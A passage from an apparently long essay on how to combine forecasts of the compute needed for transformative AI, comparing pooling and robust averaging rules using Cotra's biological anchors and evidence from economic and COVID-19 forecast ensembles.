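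Whether that extra width is a fault depends on where the estimates come from. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) proves that if several differing forecasts each have the right width, any linear pool of them is too wide. For example, two good weather forecasters might issue forecasts every day, each with the right margin of error. On a day when one forecasts 10 degrees and the other 14, their errors partly cancel and the truth is often in between, but the linear pool counts their disagreement as additional uncertainty.

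*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) quantifies the linear pool's underconfidence for a family of scoring rules that compare a forecast with what happened. If forecasters score, on average, as well as their own distributions imply, their linear pool is underconfident by twice their average disagreement. Disagreement widens the pool, which raises the error the pool implies, and it also improves the pool's actual score. Quantile averaging is better calibrated under these conditions, but users still can't take its probabilities entirely at face value.

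These proofs assume forecasters whose distributions have the right width over many forecasts. Cotra's anchors are instead rival hypotheses, weighted by how likely she thinks each is to be correct, and for rival hypotheses the ordinary rules of probability lead to the linear pool. The gap between the humps is then informative, because if either the lifetime anchor or the evolution anchor is right, the answer is near that anchor and there is no reason to expect it halfway between the two.

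The linear pool is much less convincing when several people have measured one quantity, such as the number of synapses in the brain, by the same method. Quantile averaging is then a reasonable way to let independent errors offset each other. However, it can produce overconfident results, because individual experts often give ranges that are too narrow, as Taylor and Meng point out, and averaging their percentiles keeps the result narrow. In tests on past forecasts, the linear pool has done better in some fields and quantile averaging in others.

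Taylor and Meng propose averaging along a slanted line between vertical and horizontal, at an angle fitted to past forecasts. For two normal curves whose means are three standard deviations apart, they found that the combined distribution kept two humps only when the angle was more than about 85 degrees, which is almost vertical. There are no past outcomes for the compute needed for transformative AI, so a forecaster would have to guess the angle.

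Another option is to take the median of the estimates' probabilities at each amount of compute. Hora and colleagues (2013) showed in *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* that, under certain conditions, this gives the same distribution as taking the median of the estimates' percentiles, so the choice between probabilities and percentiles largely stops mattering. With only two estimates, however, every value between them is a median, so the method helps little.

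### The case for pooling odds geometrically

Some estimates give only the probability of one event, such as 1e30 FLOP being enough, instead of a whole distribution. Many forecasters combine these probabilities by taking the geometric mean of the odds, as Epoch AI did for its judgement-based forecasts. The pooled odds are o₁^w₁ × o₂^w₂ × …, which is the logarithmic pool for a question with two possible answers.

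One argument for this method is that it preserves information in extreme probabilities. Suppose one forecaster says 20% and another says 0.1%. The ordinary average is about 10% and the geometric pool is 1.6%. If the second forecaster had said 0.001%, the ordinary average would still be about 10%, but the geometric pool would be 0.16%. Someone who gives a probability that low may have strong evidence, and the ordinary average hardly changes with the strength of that evidence.

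Another argument for the logarithmic pool is that it gives the same result whether people update on new evidence before or after pooling, provided they agree on how strongly the evidence counts for each possible requirement. At each requirement, the evidence multiplies every estimate's density by the same factor, and because the weights add up to 1, it multiplies the pooled density by that factor too. A linear pool has to adjust the weights as well, since some estimates fit the evidence better than others. Cotra did this after cutting off the low end of her distributions. She gave the lifetime anchor a lower weight and described the evidence against it as almost a factor of two.

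A reader of *Average probabilities, not log odds* added a simulation in which experts watch the same evidence accumulate, but each stops at a random time that nobody knows. Averaging the log odds did better than averaging the probabilities, because the more extreme forecasts tended to come from experts who had watched for longer.

The post itself argues for ordinary averages. Its main objection to pooling odds is that the resulting probabilities may not add up to 100%. Suppose three forecasters divide the possible requirements into below 1e30 FLOP, 1e30 to 1e36, and above 1e36. Each gives 50% to a different range and 25% to each of the other two. Pooling the odds gives each range 32.5%, or about 97% in total, although one of the ranges must contain the answer. Rescaling to 100% solves this, but then the probability for one range depends on whether anyone asked about the others.

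The other serious objection is that a single unreliable source can distort a geometric pool. Probabilities lie between zero and one, so one bad forecaster among many can't move an ordinary average by much. The logarithm of the odds has no limits, so one forecaster can pull a geometric pool down by any amount. She might give 1e30 FLOP a probability of one in a trillion out of carelessness, or because a model left something out. If she gives it exactly zero, the pooled probability is zero, whatever everyone else believes. Cotra's distributions give zero probability to anything below 1e23 FLOP, which is harmless while every anchor has the same cut-off. If only one anchor had it, a logarithmic pool would apply it to all six.

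## Deciding what to do with an extreme estimate

An extreme estimate can be a mistake, a bound or a real possibility, and a forecaster should treat it differently in each case. If it comes from faulty reasoning, she should correct it or leave it out. If it is a bound, the requirement is probably no higher (or no lower) than that value, so she should use it to limit her distribution but not average it with the central estimates. If it is a real possibility, she should keep it unchanged and give it the weight she thinks it deserves. To tell which case applies, she has to look at how someone arrived at the number, because a correct estimate can be as far from the others as a miscalculated one.

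### Three readings of the evolution anchor

Cotra used the evolution anchor in two of these ways. She treated it as a soft upper bound when she estimated a 90% chance that its compute, or less, would be enough. She also treated it as a real possibility by giving 10% of the weight to a distribution centred on 1e41 FLOP.

Cotra's arguments mostly support the bound. She reasoned that if our ancestors together performed about 3e24 FLOP every second, AlphaStar's training run amounted to less than one second of evolution. On that estimate, it should have produced something about as capable as the first animals with neurons, which were probably tiny jellyfish-like creatures. She also noted that habitats determined the size of animal populations, which were probably far larger than the evolution of intelligence required. She still left the median at 1e41, partly because lowering it by several orders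 of magnitude would have put it below the long-horizon network anchor. That seemed strange to her because the evolution hypothesis assumes less efficient training methods than the network anchors do.

Whether an extreme estimate is averaged in or used only as a bound affects the central estimate. If Cotra had used the anchor only as a bound and split its weight proportionally among the other five, the mean of the exponents would fall from 34.55 to 33.74. At 3.4 orders of magnitude per decade, the date would be more than two years earlier.

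The researcher Nuño Sempere, who did rely on the anchor as a bound, objected in 2022 that it might be much too low. Cotra counted only the computation in animals' neurons, but anyone who reran evolution would also have to simulate the surroundings those neurons respond to. Similarly, a program that learns Go needs a simulated board as well as a model. Sempere didn't know how detailed the simulated world would have to be, and thought the error could be anywhere from negligible to many orders of magnitude.

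Daniel Kokotajlo replied with a rough calculation. The neurons in Cotra's estimate perform 1e25 FLOP/s, so adding 4e24 FLOP/s for the environment would not change the rounded total. Spread over the Earth's surface, the environment's share is about 1e12 FLOP/s for each 10 m by 10 m square, roughly one high-end graphics card, which he thought was probably enough. A graphics card for every worm would instead add about seven orders of magnitude. But Kokotajlo said this hardly mattered to him, because he used the anchor only as a loose upper bound. He hadn't realised that some people placed a lot of probability near it, and he thought they should stop.

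Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered that Kokotajlo had first defended the number, then called it unimportant once others criticised his defence. Kokotajlo had also pointed out that Cotra's spreadsheet lets users set a separate rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor. Shah replied that an input can be wrong even if users can change it. He suspected that the compute needed to simulate an environment would fall more slowly than the compute needed to train a model. Shah himself gave the anchor very little weight, so they disagreed mainly about how to argue.

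Shah's distinction is still useful for anyone combining estimates, because how much an error in the evolution anchor matters depends on how the forecaster uses the anchor. In a mean of exponents where the anchor has a ninth of the weight, an error of six OOMs moves the centre by 0.67 OOMs. The same error could undo an argument that transformative AI will arrive this century because even evolution's compute will become affordable.

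### Attempts to correct the number

*Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collected the criticisms and tried to quantify each. For Sempere's objection, Ahuja and Schmidt calculated the compute needed to run one of two existing systems for a billion simulated years. Hardware running Minecraft would add about 5e27 FLOP, and a supercomputer simulating the atmosphere about 4e29. Both are far too small to change 1e41, but the calculation assumes that one such machine could simulate the whole world in enough detail, which Sempere doubted. They spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that could produce intelligence, but gave up because the answer would no longer be based on what evolution actually did.

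Other critics replaced the number with their own estimates. One blogger, assuming 1 FLOP per second for every atom, estimated that simulating life and its environment at the molecular level would take 1e60 FLOP. Ege Erdil started from the energy the Earth receives from the Sun, about 4e24 joules a year, and the minimum energy that physics requires for erasing a bit. He lowered the resulting total because physical systems use far more energy than that minimum and evolution used little of the Sun's energy, and arrived at 1e45 FLOP over a billion years.

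Ahuja and Schmidt kept Erdil's energy estimate but replaced the physical minimum with the efficiency of a human body or a human brain. They reasoned that the average joule reaching the Earth surely produced less computation than a joule a person uses. This gave upper bounds of 1.7e40 FLOP for the body and 6.1e40 for the brain, and best guesses of 1.8e37 and 8.7e37.

The arithmetic behind these bounds is less firm than it looks. A brain that runs on 20 watts and performs 1e15 FLOP/s uses 2e-14 joules per FLOP. At that rate, 4e24 joules a year for a billion years would produce about 2e47 FLOP, whereas the published bound is 6.1e40. The bound must therefore include further reductions of about six and a half OOMs, and it is only as reliable as those reductions. Ahuja and Schmidt themselves say that converting energy into FLOP may be fundamentally flawed.

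The table shows how much the choice of figure changes the mean of the exponents if the anchor keeps its weight.

| Figure for evolution (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Mean of the exponents, all six anchors |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8e37 | Ahuja and Schmidt's best guess, from the body's energy use | 34.13 |
| 1.7e40 | Their upper bound, same method | 34.46 |
| 1e41 | Cotra's count of neurons | 34.55 |
| 1e45 | Erdil's energy budget | 34.99 |
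| 1e48 | A graphics card for every worm | 35.32 |
| 1e60 | Molecular simulation | 36.66 |

The weighted median is 3e34 FLOP in every row. Using the 2023 upper bound changes the mean by only 0.09 OOMs. Using the best guess, which Ahuja and Schmidt don't recommend as a replacement in their summary, lowers the mean by 0.42 OOMs. But an upper bound shouldn't replace a hypothesis's median. If evolution used at most 1.7e40 FLOP, the median for the evolution hypothesis should be below that.

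Some critics think the anchor is simply a mistake. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to Scott Alexander's 2026 review, argues that computation in nematode worms has no bearing on how humans evolved, so Cotra should have dropped the anchor when she saw that worms dominated the total. This partly misreads Cotra, who used nematodes as a stand-in for our own ancestors, which she assumed were mostly tiny animals with similar nervous systems. However, her population of 1e21 is an estimate for a whole phylum (a major branch of the animal kingdom), and our direct ancestors at any moment belonged to a single species, so her figure is probably too large.

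The reply's other point is stronger. An absurd estimate is evidence of a flaw in the method that produced it, and the same method may have produced the reasonable-looking estimates. A forecaster who deletes an extreme value as a mistake should therefore check whether the other estimates rely on the same faulty step.

Marius Hobbhahn took a middle position in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*. He argued that stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is much more efficient than evolution, and that developers can skip large parts of the evolutionary process by building in human knowledge. Ahuja and Schmidt report that he would cut the anchor's weight to 3%. With Cotra's other weights unchanged, that gives a mean of 34.0.

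I think 1e41 is best read as a loose upper bound. Hardly anyone in these exchanges defends it as a likely requirement, and Cotra's own evidence suggests that engineers could do better than natural selection. A forecaster who agrees should still say that evolution's compute would probably be enough, but spread the 10% over smaller amounts.

### Cutting off the low end

Cotra treated the bottom of her range differently from the top. She ruled out estimates below 1e23 FLOP, the compute used to train AlphaStar, and discounted those between 1e23 and 1e27. AlphaStar had cost only about $1 million to train, and she thought companies would have spent much more if they had expected a large profit.

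The discount shrinks steadily as the exponent rises, so a requirement of 1e24 keeps a quarter of its probability, 1e25 keeps half and 1e26 keeps three quarters. If Cotra had left the lifetime anchor's median at 1e27 and had not updated against the anchor by almost a factor of two, it would have had 10% of the weight instead of 5%. The mean of the exponents would then be 34.10 instead of 34.55, and the date would be more than a year earlier. Most of the difference comes from the change in weight.

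Treating very low and very high estimates differently is reasonable because companies have seen what small training runs produce, but nobody has tried a run of 1e35 FLOP. The discount on low estimates should be gradual, as Cotra made it, because the absence of a transformative model could also mean that researchers hadn't yet spent a few years working out how to use the compute.

The cut-off also has to move as developers train larger models. Ahuja and Schmidt cite an Epoch AI estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. A normal curve centred on 1e27 FLOP, with a standard deviation of 3.5 OOMs, approximates the lifetime anchor. Cotra's rule removes 29% of this curve and moves its median to 2e28, close to her own figures of 30% and 1e28. If the rule started at GPT-4's compute and faded out over the same four OOMs, it would remove 53% and move the median to about 4e29.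 GPT-4 also used better algorithms than those of 2020, so the equivalent cut-off with 2020 algorithms should be higher still. The new median alone would raise the combined mean by less than 0.1 OOMs, because the anchor has so little weight.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander goes further and considers the shortest horizon "ruled out", because existing systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are now working through tasks that take hours. But he is comparing Cotra's horizon, which is how long a model waits for feedback during training, with METR's, which is the length of the tasks a finished model can do. If a model that learned mostly from predicting the next word can do work lasting hours, that is evidence for the short-horizon anchor. Deleting the anchor would also raise the mean of the exponents from 34.55 to 35.56, which would delay the date by about three years.

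### Rules that ignore where an estimate came from

Some averages automatically reduce the influence of extreme values. They are useful when there are too many estimates to examine one by one, or when the forecaster doesn't trust herself to classify them without favouring the answer she wants. Each can use weights. The examples use the exponents of Cotra's medians (28, 31, 33.48, 34.48, 38 and 41), with weights of 5, 20, 10, 30, 15 and 10 points, 90 in all.

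A trimmed mean drops a fixed share of the weight from each end. For a 20% trim the calculation goes as follows:

1. Sort the estimates from low to high. Twenty percent of 90 points is 18 points.
2. Remove 18 points from the bottom, which takes the lifetime anchor's 5 and 13 of the short-horizon network's 20.
3. Remove 18 points from the top, which takes the evolution anchor's 10 and 8 of the long-horizon network's 15.
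4. Average the remaining 54 points: 7 at 31, 10 at 33.48, 30 at 34.48 and 7 at 38. The result is 34.30.

A winsorized mean moves the same points instead of removing them. At 20%, the bottom 18 points move to 31 and the top 18 to 38, the nearest remaining values, and the mean of all 90 points is 34.38. At 10%, the rule replaces 9 points at each end. The evolution anchor has 10 points, all at 41, so nine are replaced with the value of the tenth and the anchor doesn't change. The lifetime anchor still moves up to 31, and the mean rises to 34.71. With a few heavily weighted estimates, a small change in the percentage can determine whether an extreme estimate is affected at all.

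Huber's estimator, which Peter Huber proposed in 1964, gives full weight to estimates near the centre and less to those further away. The forecaster chooses a distance k and starts from the median. If an estimate is further than k from the median, she multiplies its original weight by k divided by its distance. She then takes the weighted mean and repeats the calculation with distances measured from that mean, until the result stops changing. With k at 3 OOMs, the evolution anchor is 6.5 OOMs from the median, so it keeps 46% of its weight in the first pass. That pass gives 34.35, and the result settles at 34.23.

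The usual method sets k from the data. It takes the median distance of the estimates from their median, multiplies it by 1.48 to approximate a standard deviation, and multiplies that by 1.345. For the six anchors, the median distance is 3.48 OOMs, so k is 6.9, and no anchor is that far from the center. The estimates are so scattered that this method doesn't treat 1e41 FLOP as an outlier. No anchor loses any weight, and the result is the ordinary mean, 34.55.

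The last option is to adjust the weights directly. A common method weights each forecaster in inverse proportion to the mean squared error of their past estimates. If one forecaster has typically missed by one OOM and another by two, their weights are in the ratio of 4 to 1, or 80% and 20%. Nobody can do this for the anchors, because no one has yet trained a transformative model to compare them with.

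The forecaster can also reduce the weight of estimates that are far from the rest, for example by dividing each weight by 1 + (d/3)², where d is the distance from the median in OOMs. The six anchors then give 34.29, and the medium-horizon network's share of the weight rises from 33% to 53%. This method favors estimates that agree even when they aren't independent, so several copies of one model would raise each other's weights and lower those of the other models.

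| Rule | Mean of the exponents | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 34.55 | 3.5e34 |
| 10% trimmed | 34.39 | 2.5e34 |
| 20% trimmed | 34.30 | 2.0e34 |
| 10% winsorized | 34.71 | 5.2e34 |
| 20% winsorized | 34.38 | 2.4e34 |
| Huber, k = 3 OOMs | 34.23 | 1.7e34 |
| Weights by distance | 34.29 | 1.9e34 |

The results differ by at most half an order of magnitude, or about a year and a half, which is less than the difference between treating the evolution anchor as a bound and treating it as a real possibility. Their closeness is only weak evidence that the central estimate is sound, because a symmetric trim removes weight from both ends at once and can't show whether high and low estimates were offsetting each other.

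Trimming also doesn't correct for averaging on the wrong scale. In FLOP, the 10% trimmed mean is 1.4e39 because one remaining estimate, 1e41, outweighs all the others. The 20% trimmed mean is 1.3e37, and nearly all of it comes from the long-horizon network estimate.

### What the rules cost

If the errors follow a normal distribution, extreme values are informative and the ordinary mean is the most precise average. A forecaster with many such estimates would need about 106 of them in a 10% trimmed mean to match the precision of 100 in an ordinary mean, 114 in a 20% trimmed mean, 110 in a 20% winsorized mean, 105 with Huber's estimator at the usual k, and 157 with the median. All but the median give up little precision in exchange for protection against gross errors. These figures don't show which rule has forecast best in practice, which can be tested only in fields with known outcomes.

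Bias is a larger problem when the true distribution is lopsided. Suppose the exponent has a minimum of 28 and a mean of 32, and follows an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail. The 10% trimmed mean is then 31.3, the 20% trimmed mean is 31.0 and the median is 30.8. Collecting more estimates doesn't help, because the high values that trimming removes still lie further from the centre than the low ones. A forecast based on the 20% trim would be about three years too early. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor this shape, with a long tail towards higher values.

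The rules can also remove a minority that is right. Suppose eight forecasters estimate about 1e31 FLOP, and two estimate 1e38 because they noticed that the system must learn from feedback that takes months to arrive. Trimming 20% from each end removes both high estimates and keeps six of the eight lower ones. The same trim removes more than half of the long-horizon network's weight in Cotra's list, although she called that anchor the "naive default" view.

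This drawback is enough to rule out trimming Cotra's anchors. Her weights are the probabilities she gives to rival hypotheses, so trimming 20% from each end assigns zero probability to possibilities she considers 40% likely in total. No evidence supports that, and the forecaster would do better to argue about each anchor's weight. Trimming suits repeated attempts to measure one quantity, such as the brain's FLOP/s, for which Ahuja and Schmidt cite published figures from 1e12 to 7e21. Even there, the forecaster should choose the percentage before calculating anything and look up the reasoning behind any estimates the trim removes.

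## Which averaging rules did best where forecasts could be scored

Economists and epidemiologists publish forecasts every quarter or every week and learn the actual figures soon afterwards, so researchers can apply each averaging rule to old forecasts and see which would have come closest. The plain average with equal weights has been surprisingly hard to beat, except where some of the forecasts were wildly wrong.

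### Economic forecasts

*The Combination of Forecasts* (Winkler and Makridakis, 1983) tested five procedures for estimating weights, and two produced more accurate forecasts overall than a simple, unweighted average of the same forecasting methods. When Clemen and Winkler (1986) combined forecasts of gross national product, the simple average was one of three approaches that outperformed the rest. Another of the three treats the forecasters' errors as independent, although economists who look at the same data tend to make the same mistakes.

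*Simple robust averages of forecasts* (Jose and Winkler, 2008) provides the best evidence on trimmed and winsorized means. Both rules were slightly more accurate than the ordinary mean on its data and reduced the risk of a large error. Trimming 10–30% of the forecasts or winsorizing 15–45% worked well, and the best amount was larger when the individual forecasts varied more. The difference between the two rules was small. This advice does not extend to rival hypotheses like Cotra's six anchors, because the forecasters in the study were all predicting the same quantity. If it did, the anchors' span of 13 orders of magnitude would call for heavy trimming.

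The European Central Bank has surveyed professional forecasters every quarter since 1999 about inflation, GDP growth and unemployment in the euro area. About 50 forecasters answer in a typical round, which is about half of those who have ever taken part. *Combining expert forecasts* (Genre, Kenny and colleagues, 2013) used the survey to compare the simple average with trimmed means, weights based on past performance, statistically optimal weights and several more elaborate methods. Each rule could use only the data available before the forecast. Only a few of the rules beat the simple average for GDP growth and unemployment, but more did for inflation.

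When a researcher tests many rules on the same data, some will look good by luck. If 20 independent rules are no better than the simple average, and each has a 5% chance of appearing significantly better, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Genre and colleagues corrected for this with a test called White's reality check, and concluded that nobody should assume the improvements would persist. An earlier version of the same research, *Combining the forecasts in the ECB survey of professional forecasters* (Kenny, Genre and colleagues, 2010), had reported that the improvement for inflation remained significant after a correction of this kind.

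It takes many forecasts to detect a small difference in accuracy between two averaging rules, so a rule's failure to beat the simple average is weak evidence that it is no better.

Choosing carefully which forecasts to average can matter more than the averaging rule. Winkler and Lichtendahl (2020), in *Why do some combinations perform better than others?*, studied the M4 competition, a large forecasting contest in which the best combination used nine methods. They dropped the methods with low accuracy or highly correlated errors and combined the rest with a simple robust rule. The result was almost as accurate as the best combination and easier to produce.

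### Why estimated weights often lose to equal ones

Equal weights do well even though it seems that giving more weight to forecasters who have been more accurate should help. Forecasters call this the forecast combination puzzle. *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (Smith and Wallis, 2009) attributes it to error in estimating the weights. They have to be estimated from a limited record of past errors, and the estimates can be so noisy that the combined forecast is less accurate than it would be with equal weights.

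An example with two forecasters shows how this happens. Suppose their errors are independent and average zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 1.2 percentage points. The best weight for the first forecaster is

w₁ = σ₂² / (σ₁² + σ₂²) = 1.44 / 2.44 = 59%

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations. With this weight, the mean squared error of the combination is 0.590. With equal weights it is 0.610, so knowing the right weights would improve the forecast by only about 3%.

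In practice nobody knows the standard deviations. If the forecaster estimates them from ten past errors per person, the estimated weight is sometimes 40% and sometimes 75%, and the mean squared error averages 0.643, which is 5% worse than with equal weights. To match equal weights, she would need about 28 past errors per person, or seven years of a quarterly survey.

Estimated weights are worthwhile when the forecasters differ a lot in accuracy. If the second forecaster's standard deviation were 2 instead of 1.2, equal weights would give a mean squared error of 1.25, while weights estimated from ten past errors would give about 0.86. But this assumes that the better forecaster stays better. If the ranking changes every few months, the record of past errors is out of date by the time it is long enough to use.

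The weights become even noisier if the forecaster also estimates how strongly the errors are correlated. Smith and Wallis found support for the common advice to ignore these correlations when estimating weights, which is consistent with the GNP forecasts, where assuming independence worked well.

### Cases and deaths from COVID-19

During the pandemic, dozens of research teams sent weekly forecasts to the U.S. COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined them for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Each team gave a set of percentiles for the number of cases or deaths in each state one to four weeks ahead. The Hub combined the forecasts separately at each percentile, as in quantile averaging, and at first used the mean of the teams' values.

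The Hub's researchers evaluated the rules using the weighted interval score, which is measured in cases or deaths, and where lower is better. It penalises each percentile according to how far it was from the truth and on which side. Suppose the 90th percentile of a forecast is 100 deaths. If 150 people die, the penalty is 2 × 0.9 × 50, or 90. If 50 die, it is 2 × 0.1 × 50, or 10. The second penalty is smaller because the true number should fall below the 90th percentile 90% of the time. The score for the whole forecast is the average penalty over all the percentiles.

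The Hub replaced the mean with the median in July 2020. *Comparing ensemble approaches for short-term probabilistic COVID-19 forecasts in the U.S.* explained the choice that October, when more than 50 models were forecasting weekly deaths by state. Brooks, Ray and colleagues (2020) compared the mean, the median and a weighted mean whose weights they refitted each week to the previous four weeks. The median and the weighted mean scored about equally well, and both nearly always did at least as well as the plain mean. The Hub kept the median because it was simpler and its accuracy varied less from week to week.

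A longer evaluation, *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (Ray, Brooks and colleagues, 2022), found that the mean and the median had similar scores in most weeks, but the mean occasionally failed badly because a single team had submitted an extreme forecast. Some extreme forecasts came from software errors, others from wrong assumptions or from models that could not handle faulty input data. In February 2021, for example, Ohio added a large backlog of deaths to its count at once, and models that treated the spike as real produced forecasts several orders of magnitude apart.

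The median also did better than the mean in Europe, where a sister project collected forecasts for 32 countries. For weekly deaths, the mean's average score was about 666 deaths worse than the median's.

Taylor and Taylor (2022), in *Interval forecasts of weekly incident and cumulative COVID-19 mortality*, measured the same gap in percentages. They used 60 models, 52 locations (the United States, its 50 states and Washington, D.C.) and at least 74 weekly rounds of forecasts, giving roughly 15,000 forecasts for each rule. The median's weighted interval score was 7% better than the mean's for new deaths each week and 43% better for cumulative deaths, and for the 95% interval alone it was 65% better. They attribute such differences partly to the number of outlying forecasts.

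In their earlier study of cumulative deaths, however, which covered only the 40 weeks up to January 2021, the mean generally beat the median after the first ten weeks, and weighted methods did best overall. Much of the median's advantage therefore depends on whether the test period includes very bad forecasts.

The Hub's mean was an average of counts, which made it especially vulnerable to extreme forecasts. If 19 models forecast 100 deaths and one forecasts 100,000, the mean is about 5,100 and the median is 100. Averaging the logarithms, which is the same as averaging exponents, would give about 141. The COVID-19 results are therefore good evidence against averaging raw numbers that differ by orders of magnitude, but much weaker evidence on whether the median is better than the mean of the exponents.

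### When past performance helped

Ray and colleagues also tested "trained" ensembles, which use each model's recent record to set its weight. The researchers scored every model over the previous 12 weeks relative to a naive baseline, kept the ten best, and gave each a weight proportional to exp(−θ × relative score). A θ of zero gives equal weights, and a larger θ favours the more accurate models. With a θ of 5, a model with a relative score of 0.8 gets 2.7 times the weight of one with a score of 1. They chose a new θ every week to fit the recent data.

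| Forecasts | Period | Trained ensembles compared with the equal-weight median |
|---|---|---|
| US deaths | July 2020 to April 2021 | Better |
| US cases | July 2020 to April 2021 | Better |
| US deaths | May 2021 to March 2022 | Better |
| US cases | May 2021 to March 2022 | Worse, by about 2,000 (weighted mean) or 2,400 (weighted median) cases |
| European deaths and cases | May 2021 to March 2022 | Worse |

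The researchers designed their ensembles using the first period, so the later one is the fairer test. The US data included 19,256 combinations of state, date and forecast horizon over both periods. Leaving out the 531 affected by faulty reporting did not change the ranking of the methods.

Training worked for deaths because the same few models kept forecasting well. Deaths follow cases by some weeks, so a model that uses recent case numbers has a lasting advantage. Case forecasts have no comparable early signal. In July 2021 only one model, Karlen-pypm, predicted the rapid growth at the start of the Delta wave, and it had by far the best score. It kept predicting growth as the wave faded, and within weeks it had the worst score, just after the trained ensemble had increased the model's weight. Another model did much the same in the Omicron wave the following January.

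In Europe, about half of the models covered only a few countries, so choosing the top ten models across the continent often left a country with only a few forecasts to combine.

Capping the weight of any single model helped with the unstable rankings. For US cases, limiting each model to 20% or 30% substantially improved the scores, mostly around the peaks of the waves. A 10% limit, which amounts to an equal-weight median of the ten best models, was too strict for both cases and deaths. Ray and colleagues tested the caps on data they had already seen, so the size of the gain is uncertain. The Hub switched its official death forecasts to the trained ensemble in November 2021 and adopted a 30% limit in January 2022.

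Ray and colleagues were wary of having the Hub delete extreme forecasts before averaging, because a correct forecast can look just as extreme as a wrong one. At the start of each new wave, no more than two models accurately predicted the growth in cases. Their forecasts closely resembled others that had predicted exponential growth at times when none came, so a rule that removed outliers automatically would have removed both kinds. The median had a milder version of this weakness, since it also ignored the one or two models that were right.

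Combining still beat relying on a single model in most cases. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, found that over the first year and a half of the pandemic the Hub's ensemble forecast US deaths more accurately than any contributing model. The European results were more mixed. According to *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations*, the ensemble beat at least three quarters of the models in 30 of 32 countries for deaths and in 22 for cases. It beat every model in only eight countries for deaths and three for cases. A single model often did better, but a forecaster would have had to know in advance which one.

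### Weighting experts by test questions

When experts estimate a one-off quantity, such as the chance that a particular dam fails, they have no record of similar forecasts to score. The risk analyst Roger Cooke developed a way to create one, often called the classical model. The analyst asks each expert test questions from the same field, whose answers the analyst knows and the experts don't. The experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for each question, and the analyst weights the experts by how well they do. The method can also weight models, and *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) applied it to 22 COVID-19 models across 49 states.

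An expert's weight depends mostly on a calibration score. If her percentiles are accurate, about 5% of the true answers should fall below her 5th percentile, 45% between that and her median, 45% between the median and her 95th percentile, and 5% above it. The score is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed. On ten questions, an expert with 1, 4, 4 and 1 true answers in the four ranges scores 0.83. An expert with 3, 2, 2 and 3 scores 0.0018, because six of the ten answers fall outside her 90% ranges.

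The analyst multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which rewards narrower distributions but usually differs much less between experts than calibration does. Experts whose calibration is below a threshold get no weight. In the example, the first expert would get about 460 times as much weight as the second before the information score is applied. The method often relies on a few people, and a couple of test questions can decide who they are.

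Critics objected to how supporters of performance weighting had shown that it works. The true value of the quantity of interest seldom becomes known, so early comparisons scored the combined forecasts on the same test questions that had set the weights. This gave performance weights a built-in advantage over equal weights, which don't use the answers to those questions.

Abigail Colson and Cooke responded to this in 2017 with cross-validation. They set the weights using some of the test questions, scored the combined forecasts on the rest, and repeated this for many splits of the questions. Performance weights still scored better than equal weights in most of the studies they examined. They did so by producing narrower distributions, although equal weights tended to be better calibrated on the held-out questions.

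This answers part of the objection. When eight of ten questions set the weights, only two are left to judge calibration, too few to show much. The overall score also multiplies calibration by information, so it favours narrow distributions, and someone more worried about overconfidence might prefer equal weights on the same evidence. Finally, the held-out questions are still test questions, and an expert who knows the field's published figures may do well on them without being any better at judging quantities nobody has measured.

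### How far these results apply to compute estimates

Rules that learn from past errors cannot be used for the compute requirement, because it has no outcomes yet. Even with 19,256 combinations to score, the trained ensembles in the US COVID-19 comparison failed for cases. Forecasters could still use test questions in Cooke's style, such as the size of the largest training run or the price of a FLOP next year, because the answers will soon be known. But predicting hardware prices well does not show that a forecaster can judge whether a model needs feedback after seconds or after months, and Cotra's estimates depend far more on that judgment than on hardware prices.

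Weights chosen by judgement are noisy too, so the lesson from Smith and Wallis is relevant even without data. Epoch AI's staff gave Cotra's model weights ranging from 0.14 to 0.83. The highest is almost three times what the Hub allowed for a model with months of scored forecasts. It is sensible to average several people's weights, as Epoch AI did, and to check the result against equal weights. For Cotra's six anchors, equal weights give a mean exponent of 34.33 instead of 34.55, a difference of about eight months at 3.4 OOMs per decade. Cotra's choice of weights therefore affects this mean less than her choice of anchors, which equal weighting does not change.

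The economic and epidemic results also depend on errors that partly offset each other. Errors may do the same among several estimates of one input, such as the brain's FLOP/s. But the finding that an average usually beats most individual forecasts does not apply to rival hypotheses such as the lifetime and evolution anchors.

Compute estimates also differ from one another by more than the errors in most scored forecasts. They routinely differ by more than a factor of ten, while a bad economic forecast misses by a few percentage points and a typical COVID-19 forecast was wrong by much less than a factor of ten. The closest parallel is the few weeks when the Hub's models were orders of magnitude apart, and the average of the raw numbers failed in those weeks. This strongly supports combining exponents rather than FLOP, and using a median when some estimates may contain gross errors.

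The waves of COVID-19 cases also provide a real example of a minority of models being right when a median or a trimmed mean would leave them out. New case counts soon showed which of the Hub's models had been right, but similar evidence about compute requirements may take years to arrive.

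## Testing the result by removing estimates

A deletion test removes one or more estimates, scales up the remaining weights so that they again add up to 1, and recalculates the centre. Before starting, the forecaster should decide how large a change would matter to her, such as one order of magnitude or a date outside the 2040s. If she chooses the threshold afterwards, she can make almost any result look stable. The tests then go from small deletions to large ones:

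1. Remove each estimate on its own.
2. Remove the lowest and the highest together, then two from each end.
3. Remove only the high estimates, then only the low ones.
4. Remove whole families of estimates that share a method or an input.
5. Search for the smallest set whose removal changes the conclusion.

### How far one estimate moves the mean

Suppose the weighted mean of all the exponents is m, and the forecaster removes an estimate x with weight w. The estimate contributed w × x to the mean, so the others contribute m − wx between them. Their weights add up to 1 − w, so the new mean is (m − wx)/(1 − w). Subtracting the old mean gives the change:

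Change in the mean = w(m − x) / (1 − w)

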